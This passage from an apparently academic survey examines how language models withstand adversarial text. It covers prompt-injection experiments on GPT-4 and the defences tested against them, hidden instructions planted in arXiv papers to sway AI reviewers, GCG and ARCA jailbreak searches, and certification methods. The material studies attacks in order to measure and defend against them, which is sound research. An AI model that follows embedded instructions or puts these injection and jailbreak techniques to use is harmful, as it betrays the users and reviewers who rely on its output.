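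GPT-4 gave the answer the attacker wanted for 97% of the reviews and 95% of the spam messages. Without an attack, it was wrong on 4% of texts in the sentiment task and 8% in the spam task, so ordinary mistakes explain only a small part of these rates.

Liu and colleagues' attacker also needed no search, and wrote the added text without querying the model or knowing the user's instruction. By contrast, Formento and colleagues' strongest word-swap attack on GPT-4o needed a long search and succeeded on only 28% of film reviews. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-4 and different texts, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A model's resistance to synonym swaps is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to an added instruction.

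The experiment's prompt layout may have made GPT-4 easier to attack. The researchers put the user's instruction in the system message, which developers use to set up an application, and put the text to be classified, including the attacker's instruction, in the user's message. GPT-4 normally receives requests in the user's message, so it had learned to follow instructions placed there.

Models other than GPT-4 were also vulnerable. Across ten models and all 49 combinations, the combined attack scored 0.62 on average, where 1 means that the model performed the attacker's task perfectly. A model that is bad at summarising will score poorly on an injected summarising task even if it follows the injected instruction fully. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared each response with the model's response to the attacker's task alone. By that measure, the average was 0.78.

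Larger models were generally more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and the attack's score. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at following instructions and therefore more likely to follow the attacker's. The ten models differ in too many other ways to establish this, but a defence called Jatmo relies on similar reasoning. It takes a model that has had no instruction tuning and fine-tunes it to do one task. The model should not follow an injected instruction because it has never learned to follow any. The result resembles the older trained classifiers and lacks the flexibility of an aligned model.

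Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not address this weakness, because the attacker's task, such as classifying a second text message, can be harmless in itself. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, where the task is unsafe.

Embedded instructions follow the most important rule of the older work, that the correct answer must not change. A spam message is still spam when someone adds an instruction to it. But they break Jin and colleagues' requirement that the text read naturally, since a person would notice an order to a computer at the end of a film review. Hiding the instruction can keep a person from noticing it, but doesn't make the text natural. A good distractor sentence follows both rules, although an unrelated remark about cats in an arithmetic problem reads oddly. Both kinds of addition change the text's content, which a synonym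 swap is supposed to preserve, but they can leave everything relevant to the answer in place.

A model that follows an instruction embedded in a text has arguably not misread it, since the text does contain the instruction. A trained classifier's answer could be judged by the label alone, but judging a general model's answer also requires deciding whose instruction the model should follow. Liu and colleagues' tests give priority to the user's instruction, which is the only sensible rule for a spam filter.

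### Defences against embedded instructions

Liu and colleagues tested five ways to stop GPT-4 from following the attacker's instruction. The table shows their results for the two old tasks in percent, with attack scores averaged over all seven injected tasks.

| Defence | Attack score, sentiment | Attack score, spam | Accuracy without attack, sentiment | Accuracy without attack, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
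| None | 76 | 76 | 96 | 92 |
| Paraphrase the text first | 18 | 25 | 93 | 90 |
| Break words into smaller pieces | 27 | 38 | 94 | 71 |
| Mark where the text begins and ends | 51 | 65 | 92 | 92 |
| Repeat the user's task after the text | 26 | 57 | 92 | 86 |
| Warn the model in advance | 48 | 28 | 95 | 92 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that none of these defences is sufficient, and that paraphrasing has the drawback of lowering average performance by 14 points when there is no attack. On sentiment and spam, however, performance fell by only two or three points. Most of the average loss came from grammar correction, where the score fell from 48 to 1, and from hate detection. Paraphrasing is therefore a more reasonable defence for a review classifier than the average suggests, though the attack still worked fairly often, and the researchers had not adapted the attack to the defence.

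Another approach is to detect and reject altered texts. Checking for unusual wording missed every attack on the sentiment and spam tasks, because an embedded instruction can be fluent English. Checking whether the model's answer is valid fails when the attacker only wants the opposite label, since "genuine" is a valid answer for a spam filter. GPT-4 caught all the altered texts when the researchers asked it whether each one was safe to process, but it also rejected 83% of unaltered texts in the spam task.

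The best detector prompted the model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that followed. If the code was missing from the response, something in the text had probably overridden the request. The detector missed 1% of the combined attacks on sentiment analysis and 5% of those on spam detection, with no false alarms on either task. But when the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis, it missed 77% of a weaker kind of attack on reviews, in which the added text only told the model to disregard its earlier instruction.

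These success rates are for models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones, but defences are still hard to test. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested later defences against existing and adaptive attacks on varied tasks, and checked whether the defences damaged the model's general abilities. They found the defences less successful than earlier papers had reported. *PIArena* (2026) notes that most available test collections still cannot evaluate defences comprehensively. A low success rate for the original attacks on a newly defended model would therefore have the same weakness as a good score on AdvGLUE.

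### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the news outlet *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers posted on the preprint server arXiv. The text was white or tiny, so a program could extract it without a person reading the page seeing it. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the original report. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the review in detail, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

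The same searches found no cases on four other preprint servers, and a search on Google Scholar found none in published papers. Lin treats the count of 18 as a lower bound. Authors could put an instruction in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and conference submissions are often not public. A search for known phrases would also miss instructions that are worded differently.

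One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin doubts that defence, because a trap doesn't need to help the author. An instruction to review a different paper would expose an AI-written review just as well. He also points out that many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

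Experiments show that hidden instructions can change an AI-written review. Lin cites a study in which inserted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, and reports success rates as high as 98.6% across different models. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes an attack that combines hidden text with cues that the subject has changed, and refines the wording over several rounds. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments.

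The effect on real reviews is unknown. Lin cites an estimate that AI systems had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release, so some reviewers may well have given these papers to a model. Others may have used a model only to polish their own comments, without giving it the paper. Lin reports no case in which a hidden instruction changed an actual review or an acceptance decision. Such a case would be hard to find, because an author whose instruction worked would have good reason to delete it before the paper was published.

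## Comparisons of model size, training and reasoning time

Word changes have generally fooled large aligned models less often than classifiers trained on labelled data, but alignment may not be the reason. GPT-4 is also far larger than BERT, was trained on far more text, and is given its task in an instruction instead of a labelled dataset. Some newer models also reason at length before answering. To find out which difference matters, an experiment would have to change one and hold the others fixed, and few experiments come close to that.

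### Size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues compared classifiers built from ten Pythia models. The models have the same design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so size is almost the only difference between them. The classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 labelled examples, without safety training.

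Two of the six tasks were old ones, detecting spam and classifying IMDB film reviews. In two others, models chose which of two conversations showed the more helpful or the more harmless assistant. In the last two, they judged whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer.

The attacks added a string to the end of the text instead of swapping words. The main attack, GCG, was the search that Zou and colleagues had used to draw out harmful responses. It starts with ten arbitrary tokens, uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tests 128 of them, keeps the best and repeats. In one example, it added a string beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" to a genuine company email about a failed download. Such strings rarely change the correct label, and the researchers checked a sample by hand for the four tasks where the design did not guarantee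 that the label would stay the same.

In the comparison of model sizes, GCG ran for ten rounds on the spam, IMDB and password tasks but only two on the others, so that the success rates would not all be close to 0% or 100%. The rates can therefore be compared between sizes but not between tasks.

On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate, and on word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam, and the attack's success varied less between sizes than it did for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Qwen2.5 was trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by larger models. The amount and kind of training text may therefore also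 affect robustness, but their experiment did not isolate that effect.

Model size has an equally uneven effect on resistance to synonym swaps. When Yang and colleagues attacked fine-tuned T5 models on AG's News, after-attack accuracy rose steadily from 36.1% with 60 million parameters to 84.7% with 11 billion. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, it fell from 24.2% to 5.3% at 770 million parameters, then recovered to 22.5% at 11 billion. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as the 7-billion one on both film-review datasets.

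The type of model made a larger difference than its size. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 23% of reviews against an OPT model with 125 million parameters, a lower rate than against any of the T5 models, including one almost 90 times as large. OPT and Llama generate text with a single network, while T5 uses one network to read and another to write. Yang and colleagues conclude that the single-network design is more robust, but TextFooler's success against Qwen2.5, which also has that design, suggests that their search may work badly on it.

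### More computation for the attacker and the defender

A success rate at one budget says little about a more persistent attacker. In Howe and colleagues' tests, success rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack. They fitted it with

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = *a* log₁₀ κ + *b*,

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and task. While success is rare, ρ is roughly proportional to κ^*a*. If *a* were 0.5, for example, four times the computation would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%. Larger models always cost more to attack, because every query takes more computation. Larger Pythia models also needed more rounds of search, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number.

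Adversarial training helped much more reliably than increasing model size. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 training texts using the current model, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the original data. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought them below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

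These gains are far larger than those from retraining on synonym swaps, perhaps because a string of gibberish in a fixed place is easier to learn to ignore. When the researchers moved the string to 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their resistance, while some smaller ones improved little. When they moved it to the front, no model resisted it reliably. Moving the distractor sentence had a similar effect on retrained question-answering systems.

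If both sides spend more, the attacker gains at every size tested. To keep a success rate of 2%, the attacker's computation *A* has to grow with the computation *D* spent on adversarial training roughly as

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*, with *s* < 1.

If *s* were 0.8, doubling *D* would mean the attacker needed only about 1.7 times as much compute. Larger models start from a better position, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could come to need less compute than attack if the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

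This kind of training probably explains little of chat models' resistance to altered reviews, because alignment training does not normally include them. It may explain some of their resistance to harmful requests. In the one test of harmful output, Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently harder to attack. They attribute this to safety training, from which larger models appear to learn more per example.

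### Training on one dataset

According to the shortcut hypothesis, trained classifiers are fragile because they learn cues that hold only in the single dataset they were trained on. In the invented review from earlier, the acting feels "lifeless". Suppose "lifeless" appears in 50 unfavourable training reviews and no favourable ones, while "inanimate" appears only in two favourable reviews of a film about toys. A classifier relying on these associations will treat "lifeless" as strong evidence of a bad review and "inanimate" as weak evidence of a good one. Replacing "lifeless" with "inanimate" removes the cue, although a reader would still understand the complaint. Under this hypothesis, a general model is not trained to rely on the cue, because it has seen both words in many settings and receives the task as an instruction.

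Hauser and colleagues argue instead that synonym attacks work mainly by feeding poor text to the classifier. They prevented many errors by adding text similar to the attacks to BERT's training data, and an extra processing step brought the attacks' success rates below 5%. If classifiers fail on odd wording because they have seen so little of it, a model trained on internet text should do better even if dataset-specific cues play no part.

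The shortcut hypothesis predicts that a model will resist word changes better when it receives only an instruction than after fine-tuning on one dataset. Most comparisons involve small models, and several suggest the opposite. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) fine-tuned models on a few examples written as prompts, then measured what share of their performance they lost on adversarial test sets. With the basic method, these models lost a larger share than models fine-tuned on all the labelled data. Using more examples reduced the loss, although the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts that more training on one dataset will increase it. A method that also learned from unlabelled text did better than fine-tuning on all the labelled data.

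Liang, Xiao and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 model was more vulnerable with only an instruction than after fine-tuning, which is more direct evidence against the hypothesis. Xu, Kong and colleagues found that solved examples in the prompt, which do not change a model's weights, had opposite effects on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

A fine-tuned model's robustness may also depend on how it gives its answer. The usual method adds a new output layer that chooses among the labels, but a model can also learn to complete a prompt with the right word. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) compared the two methods on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 under word and character changes, and its results favour prompting. Both methods use labelled data, so misleading cues in the dataset can't alone explain a difference between them. The new layer might make the model rely more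 on those cues, or it might make the model vulnerable for some other reason.

Yang and colleagues found a similar difference in small OPT models. On IMDB, their attack succeeded 31.5% of the time against the smallest model with a new output layer and 23.0% of the time without one. But in models with at least 1.3 billion parameters, the two success rates differed by at most 1.5 points. The researchers think their search finds the most damaging direction more easily when the model has the new layer. If so, the difference comes partly from the attack.

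Shortcuts learned during fine-tuning may still explain why BERT is more fragile than GPT-4, because results from a small model that can barely follow instructions are weak evidence about a large one. A proper test would compare a strong model with and without fine-tuning on one dataset, using the same synonym search on both.

### Base and aligned versions of the same model

Researchers can isolate the effect of alignment only by giving the same altered inputs to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to its aligned version. Such comparisons appear to be rare for question answering, sentiment analysis and document classification, and their results conflict. Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna, which differ in alignment training, but they measured harmful output rather than performance on these tasks.

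Zhu and colleagues found that the aligned chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 withstood attacks better than the base model, both on film reviews and on judging whether sentences are grammatical. But they altered the instruction, not the review. Chat training teaches a model to follow instructions in many wordings, so it could easily help with a reworded instruction without helping with a reworded review.

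*Decomposed Trust* altered the text itself and found the opposite. It tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2, in two sizes, on AdvGLUE++, and the chat versions generally lost more accuracy. The paper's explanation is that chat models follow instructions and so comply with attacks, but this is unconvincing for a synonym swap, which contains no instruction.

Measuring the drop in accuracy may also have made the base models look more robust than they were. For example, a hypothetical base model might score 55% on ordinary texts and 50% on altered ones, while its chat version scores 90% and 70%. The chat version loses four times as many points but is more accurate on both sets of texts. Two other results in *Decomposed Trust* are consistent with this explanation. The 13-billion-parameter versions generally lost more accuracy than the 7-billion ones, and compressing the larger base model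 to half its size often reduced the loss. Some of AdvGLUE++'s labels also seem to be wrong, which would penalise the model that classifies the texts more accurately.

The instruction-following explanation is more persuasive for a different test in the same paper, in which models given a jailbreak instruction judged whether actions were morally wrong. The chat versions called immoral actions acceptable more often than the base versions did. Fine-tuning on mathematics, which has no connection to safety, had an even larger effect, raising the smaller base model's error rate on immoral actions from 10.2% to 91.8%.

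Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of instruction tuning by comparing T5 with Flan-T5, a version tuned on more than a thousand tasks described in words. They fine-tuned both on IMDB, then searched separately for synonym swaps that would fool each model. The table shows the attack's success rates.

| Parameters | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| 220 million | 94.6% | 88.6% |
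| 770 million | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| 3 billion | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| 11 billion | 47.5% | 66.0% |

Flan-T5 was easier to fool than T5 at four of the five sizes, although the result for the largest size is doubtful because the paper gives conflicting figures for the largest T5. Yang and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's tuning included data similar to IMDB, which made it easier for the attack to find the words that most influenced the model's predictions. Both models were trained further on IMDB, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with only an instruction. Flan-T5 also had no training on human feedback.

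None of these studies searched for new synonym swaps or distractor sentences against both a base model and its chat version while giving each only a prompt. That experiment would need care, because a base model often needs solved examples to do a task that a chat model can do from an instruction. The evidence so far does not show that alignment makes a model more resistant on the older tasks, and two of the three comparisons suggest that it makes the model slightly less resistant.

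### Reasoning time

Reasoning time is easier to isolate because researchers can make the same model reason for longer without retraining it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn them what form an attack would take.

Many of the tests used arithmetic or harder mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the space with many examples that gave the wrong kind of answer. Another had a second language model revise the text over up to 25 attempts, and a third used white-box access to optimise the numerical input directly.

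More attack effort raised the success rate, but for a fixed amount of effort, the success rate of the first of these attacks tended towards zero as reasoning time grew. In one test, the model was given 22 examples that all had the answer 42. Its reasoning included the option of following the pattern, then returned to the instruction to ignore that text and calculated 66 × 53 = 3,498.

The researchers also gave the models a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and inserted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. This is encouraging for defending against embedded instructions like those that fooled GPT-4 in 2023, though the attacker here only wanted a fixed word unrelated to the question.

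Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, and succeeded at all five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning did not always help:

- On some mathematics tasks, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern at all.
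- On requests for harmful information, an attacker could often remove the obvious bad intent and receive an answer that the rules arguably allowed. Zaremba and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the rules, which extra reasoning does not remove.
- An attack they call "Think Less" made the model reason for a shorter time. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- Unusually long reasoning could be a bad sign. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases, and some of these models had become stuck in unproductive loops.

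None of the tests used synonym swaps or sentiment analysis. The closest one gave a version of o1 images altered to mislead a classifier, and longer reasoning improved its accuracy. Longer reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered images, so part of the gain came from doing the task better in general. Reasoning might also help with an altered review, since the model can restate what the reviewer meant before choosing a label. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, did not stand out from the other models on AdvGLUE's film-review sentences.

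In a later study, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) also found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, became more robust when made to reason for longer. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This matters little for a review classifier that shows only its label, but it could matter a great deal when an attacker seeks harmful output, because the reasoning itself may contain it.

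*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. As it predicts, models that were already fairly robust gained the most, and model size did not explain this. If the proposal is right, reasoning should help more against attacks that use ordinary synonyms than against those that use gibberish, but nobody seems to have tested that on question answering, sentiment analysis or document classification.

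### Candidate causes

| Candidate cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers with added strings | Helps on IMDB, but not reliably on spam |
| Size | T5, OPT and Llama classifiers with synonym swaps | T5 improves steadily on news but not on film-review sentences |
| Training on attacked texts | Classifiers before and after adversarial training | Large gain, which disappears when the string moves to the front |
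| No training on a single dataset | Fine-tuning on few or many examples, and a small Qwen2.5 with only an instruction | Mostly the opposite of what the shortcut hypothesis predicts, but in small models |
| Instruction tuning | T5 and Flan-T5, both fine-tuned on IMDB, with synonym swaps | Flan-T5 is easier to fool at four of five sizes |
| Alignment training | Llama 2 and its chat version with altered instructions | The chat version holds up better |
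| Alignment training | Llama 2 and its chat version with a fixed set of altered texts | The chat version generally loses more accuracy |
| Reasoning time | The same o1 model with more or less reasoning, on problems and web pages with inserted text | Attacks usually succeed less often, but there is no test with synonym swaps |

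## Does a failed attack show a robust model? Tests with known answers, and proofs

An attack may rarely succeed against an aligned model because the model answers correctly under almost every permitted change, or because the search missed the changes that would have worked. In one attack on GPT-4o, a larger search raised the success rate on film reviews from 15% to 28% with no change in the model. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by testing the search on problems they know have a solution, or by proving that no permitted change affects the model's answer.

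### Upper and lower bounds

Because a search can miss errors, after-attack accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives the opposite kind of evidence, because it proves that no permitted alteration of a text changes the model's answer. The share of texts that a model classifies correctly with such a proof is its certified accuracy, and this is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy.

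Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 reviews. It still classifies 600 correctly after an attack, and researchers can certify its answers on 350 of those. Its robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, because the other 250 of the 600 are undecided. A better attack might find errors on some of them, and a better proof method might certify others, without any change in the model.

Checking every version would settle the matter, but there are usually too many. If a review has 20 replaceable words with eight substitutes each, every word has nine options, counting the original, and the review has

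9^20 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19

versions. At a billion versions a second, a complete check would take about 385 years. A search that made 1,134 queries, TextFooler's average for an IMDB review, would try about one version in 10^16. TextFooler doesn't choose its versions at random, so it finds far more errors than that fraction suggests, but it leaves nearly all of the versions untested.

Researchers can combine the two bounds only if both cover the same permitted changes. A proof for one list of synonyms doesn't cover attacks that use words outside that list.

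### Two searches for toxic output

Carlini and colleagues tested aligned models with two search methods, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA changes the attacker's text one token at a time. It uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements, then keeps the one that makes the target output most likely. The team chose ARCA because it generalises and outperforms older methods, including HotFlip. Because a word can't change slightly, GBDA assigns a probability to every token at every position, adjusts these probabilities gradually using the gradient, then draws real tokens from them.

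Each test began with a harmless conversation between a person and an assistant, which the researchers cut off after a random number of rounds. The attacker then searched for 30 tokens that would make the model produce a chosen piece of toxic text, one to three tokens long. These 30 tokens could go before or after the question in the user's message. The attacker could not change the earlier conversation or the markers that separate the speakers' turns. One of these markers always stood between the added tokens and the model's reply, so the attacker never controlled the text immediately before the reply.

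The paper describes GPT-2 as having neither chat training nor alignment, LLaMA as trained to chat but not aligned, and Vicuna as a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to prevent harmful output. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | ARCA, text after question | ARCA, text before question | GBDA, text after question | GBDA, text before question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84 | 67 | 16 | 12 |
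| LLaMA | 61 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Vicuna | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

When the added text came after the question, ARCA succeeded much less often on Vicuna than on LLaMA, which is some evidence that the fine-tuning helped. But when the text came before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna, so alignment can't explain the low rate there. GBDA's results on Vicuna are almost no evidence of robustness, because the same search succeeded at most 16% of the time on GPT-2, which had no refusal training.

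These rates may be slightly too high because any output that contained the toxic word counted as a success. The result was doubtful in fewer than ten cases. For example, Vicuna once swore at the user, then said it was joking and was programmed to be polite.

Vicuna was the only aligned model in the text experiments. The researchers did not test synonym swaps or distractor sentences, so the 8% and 6% figures for Vicuna don't cover those attacks.

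### Problems with a known solution

To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, Carlini and colleagues adopted a method that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022. They first built problems that certainly had a solution, then checked whether the searches could find one. The problems used GPT-2, and the target was a harmless but unlikely word:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack".
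2. Put every possible sequence of a few tokens in front of it, or a million random sequences if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 predicts next each time.
3. Pick the rarest prediction. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always predicts "Obama", but if the text in front is "The first name [", it will probably predict a closing bracket.
4. Give the search the word "Barack" and the closing bracket, and have it look for any text in front that produces this prediction.

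The brute-force search in the second step has already found one solution, so a search that fails has missed a solution that exists. The researchers fixed the difficulty so that about one sequence in a million gave the target. They let the search choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and also varied the length of the target, which gave eight sets of problems. They repeated the test with more tokens than the known solution needed. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved.

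| Tokens the search could choose | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

ARCA missed nearly nine in ten solutions. With ten times as many tokens, 200 where 20 were enough, it still missed more than two thirds. Extra tokens allow many more solutions, so the remaining failures are hard to explain by a shortage of solutions.

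If toxic output was reachable in every Vicuna test, and reaching it was as hard as solving the GPT-2 problems, ARCA should have succeeded about 11% of the time, close to the 8% it achieved. ARCA could therefore have had much the same success rate against a model with no robustness at all.

That supposition may be wrong. ARCA made GPT-2 produce toxic text far more often than it solved the GPT-2 problems, so its success rate depends heavily on how rare the solutions are, and nobody had measured how rare they were for Vicuna. The researchers ran the test only on GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model takes too much computation. They argue that a search that fails on an easier model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. The test therefore shows that the searches were too weak to measure Vicuna's robustness.

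A further experiment gave Carlini and colleagues reason to suspect that aligned language models weren't very robust. They attacked models that accept images as well as text, including two versions of MiniGPT-4, which passes information from an image to an unmodified copy of Vicuna. An attacker can adjust pixels gradually, which makes the search much easier than it is with text. The attack produced the chosen toxic output in every test, within 500 steps. However, the image attack isn't restricted to real words, and an image that works may have no equivalent in text. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text search could make aligned models produce harmful output.

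About a month later, Zou and colleagues showed that a stronger search succeeded against aligned models, including on targets where GBDA had found nothing. They attribute the earlier failures partly to text itself, because searching over separate tokens is computationally harder than searching over pixels. They also suggest that earlier researchers had mostly wanted to fool classifiers, where the main difficulty was keeping the text's true label unchanged. Those researchers therefore had little reason to develop a powerful search for gibberish.

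This second suggestion explains why nobody had built a better search sooner, but not why ARCA failed, since ARCA could use any tokens and didn't have to preserve a label. And if a search succeeds because it can use gibberish, its success is weak evidence of how often careful synonym changes would succeed on the old tasks.

Researchers could build similar tests for synonym swaps. A short review with five replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has 9^5, or 59,049, versions, counting the original. Researchers could run an open aligned model on all of them. Doing this for many reviews would show which ones have a version that the model gets wrong, and running a search like TextFooler on those reviews would show how often it fails to find an error that exists. People would still have to check that the altered reviews keep their meaning.

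### Interval bounds

Long texts have too many permitted versions to test one by one, so a certificate has to cover them all at once. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) did this for sentiment analysis and textual entailment. It used the substitutes from Alzantot and colleagues' attack, which allows at most eight near-synonyms per word. The median IMDB review had 10^31 permitted versions, and the maximum for any review was 10^271.

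The obvious shortcut of making the model treat all near-synonyms as the same word can merge words with opposite meanings, because near-synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those words to their own neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They used interval bound propagation instead. For each number in a word's vector, the method records the smallest and largest values among the word and its substitutes:

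ℓ_*ij* = min φ(*w*)_*j* and *u*_*ij* = max φ(*w*)_*j*, over all permitted words *w* at position *i*.

Here φ(*w*)_*j* is the *j*th number representing word *w*. From these limits, the method calculates the smallest and largest possible value of each number in the next layer, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output. If the correct label scores higher than the others throughout the final range, no combination of substitutes can change the answer.

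The final range contains every output that the permitted texts can produce, but it usually contains impossible ones too. Suppose a word and its only substitute have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model classifies a text as positive when the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5 is above zero. Both words give 0.5, so the model is robust to the swap. But the interval method keeps only the range of each number, which is 0 to 1. Those ranges also allow (0, 0), which would give −0.5, so the method can't certify the answer.

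A failed proof, then, is no better evidence of weakness than a failed attack is of strength. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training the model to be easy to certify. Their training minimised a weighted combination of the ordinary loss and the largest loss that the intervals allow:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss,

where κ sets the weight on robustness. They began with intervals of almost zero width and widened them gradually, because the model learned better that way.

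They got the upper bound on robust accuracy by running the genetic algorithm for 40 rounds, twice the limit Alzantot and colleagues had set. The table gives both bounds as percentages for 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Model and training | After-attack accuracy (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary training | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional network, random substitutions added to training data | 35.2 | 0.3 |
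| Convolutional network, interval training | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM, interval training | 64.7 | 63.0 |

With interval training, the convolutional network's robust accuracy must be between 74.2% and 75.0%, so even a perfect search would have found errors on fewer than one additional review per hundred. When the network is trained with random substitutions instead, its robust accuracy could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap comes from errors the attack missed and how much from intervals that were too wide.

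Certification was also quick, taking five seconds for 1,000 reviews, compared with over three hours for the genetic algorithm. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on ordinary reviews, which fell from 89% to 81%. Some of this loss may come from the substitutes themselves, because a model that gives the same answer for every near-synonym cannot use the differences between them, including any that matter to a person.

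*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) independently applied the same method to character changes as well as synonyms. Both projects used small networks because the intervals widen with each layer. The calculation doesn't account for values that rise and fall together. If a value *h* lies between 0 and 1, then *h* − *h* is always 0, but treating the two copies as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. If every layer doubled the width of the range, twelve layers would make it 4,096 times as wide.

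*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on the standard twelve-layer BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing uses only the model's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces the words of a text at random with related words, has the classifier label many such versions, and takes the most common label. Its certificate applies to that label, which may differ from the one the classifier gives the original text.

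The vote is hard to manipulate because the random replacement overwrites most of an attacker's changes. Suppose the attacker changes "dull" to "drab". The procedure then replaces "drab" with a random word from a set of up to 100 related words. If that set is almost the same as the one for "dull", the classifier receives almost the same mixture of texts as before, so the vote can hardly change.

Ye and colleagues turn this into a bound. For each word *i*, let *q*_*i* be the smallest share of its replacement set that also belongs to the set of one of its permitted synonyms. If the attacker may change every word in a text of *L* words, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

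*q*_X = 1 − *q*_1 × *q*_2 × … × *q*_*L*.

In the worst case, the correct label loses this much and its closest rival gains as much. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

correct label's share − closest rival's share − 2*q*_X > 0.

In an invented review with three replaceable words, each with an overlap of 95%, *q*_X is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. If the vote is 90% to 10%, the margin is 0.80 − 2*q*_X, or about 0.51, and the certificate holds. With 20 such words, *q*_X rises to 0.64, and the certificate fails even if the vote is unanimous, because twice 0.64 is more than 1. If the overlap is 99%, *q*_X for 20 words is 0.18, and the certificate holds again with a vote of 90% to 10%. Long texts therefore need replacement sets that overlap almost completely.

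The researchers can't calculate the exact vote because that would require judging every random version, so they estimate it from a sample. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee with a small chance of error, such as 1%. They also prove that no tighter bound is possible from the vote alone.

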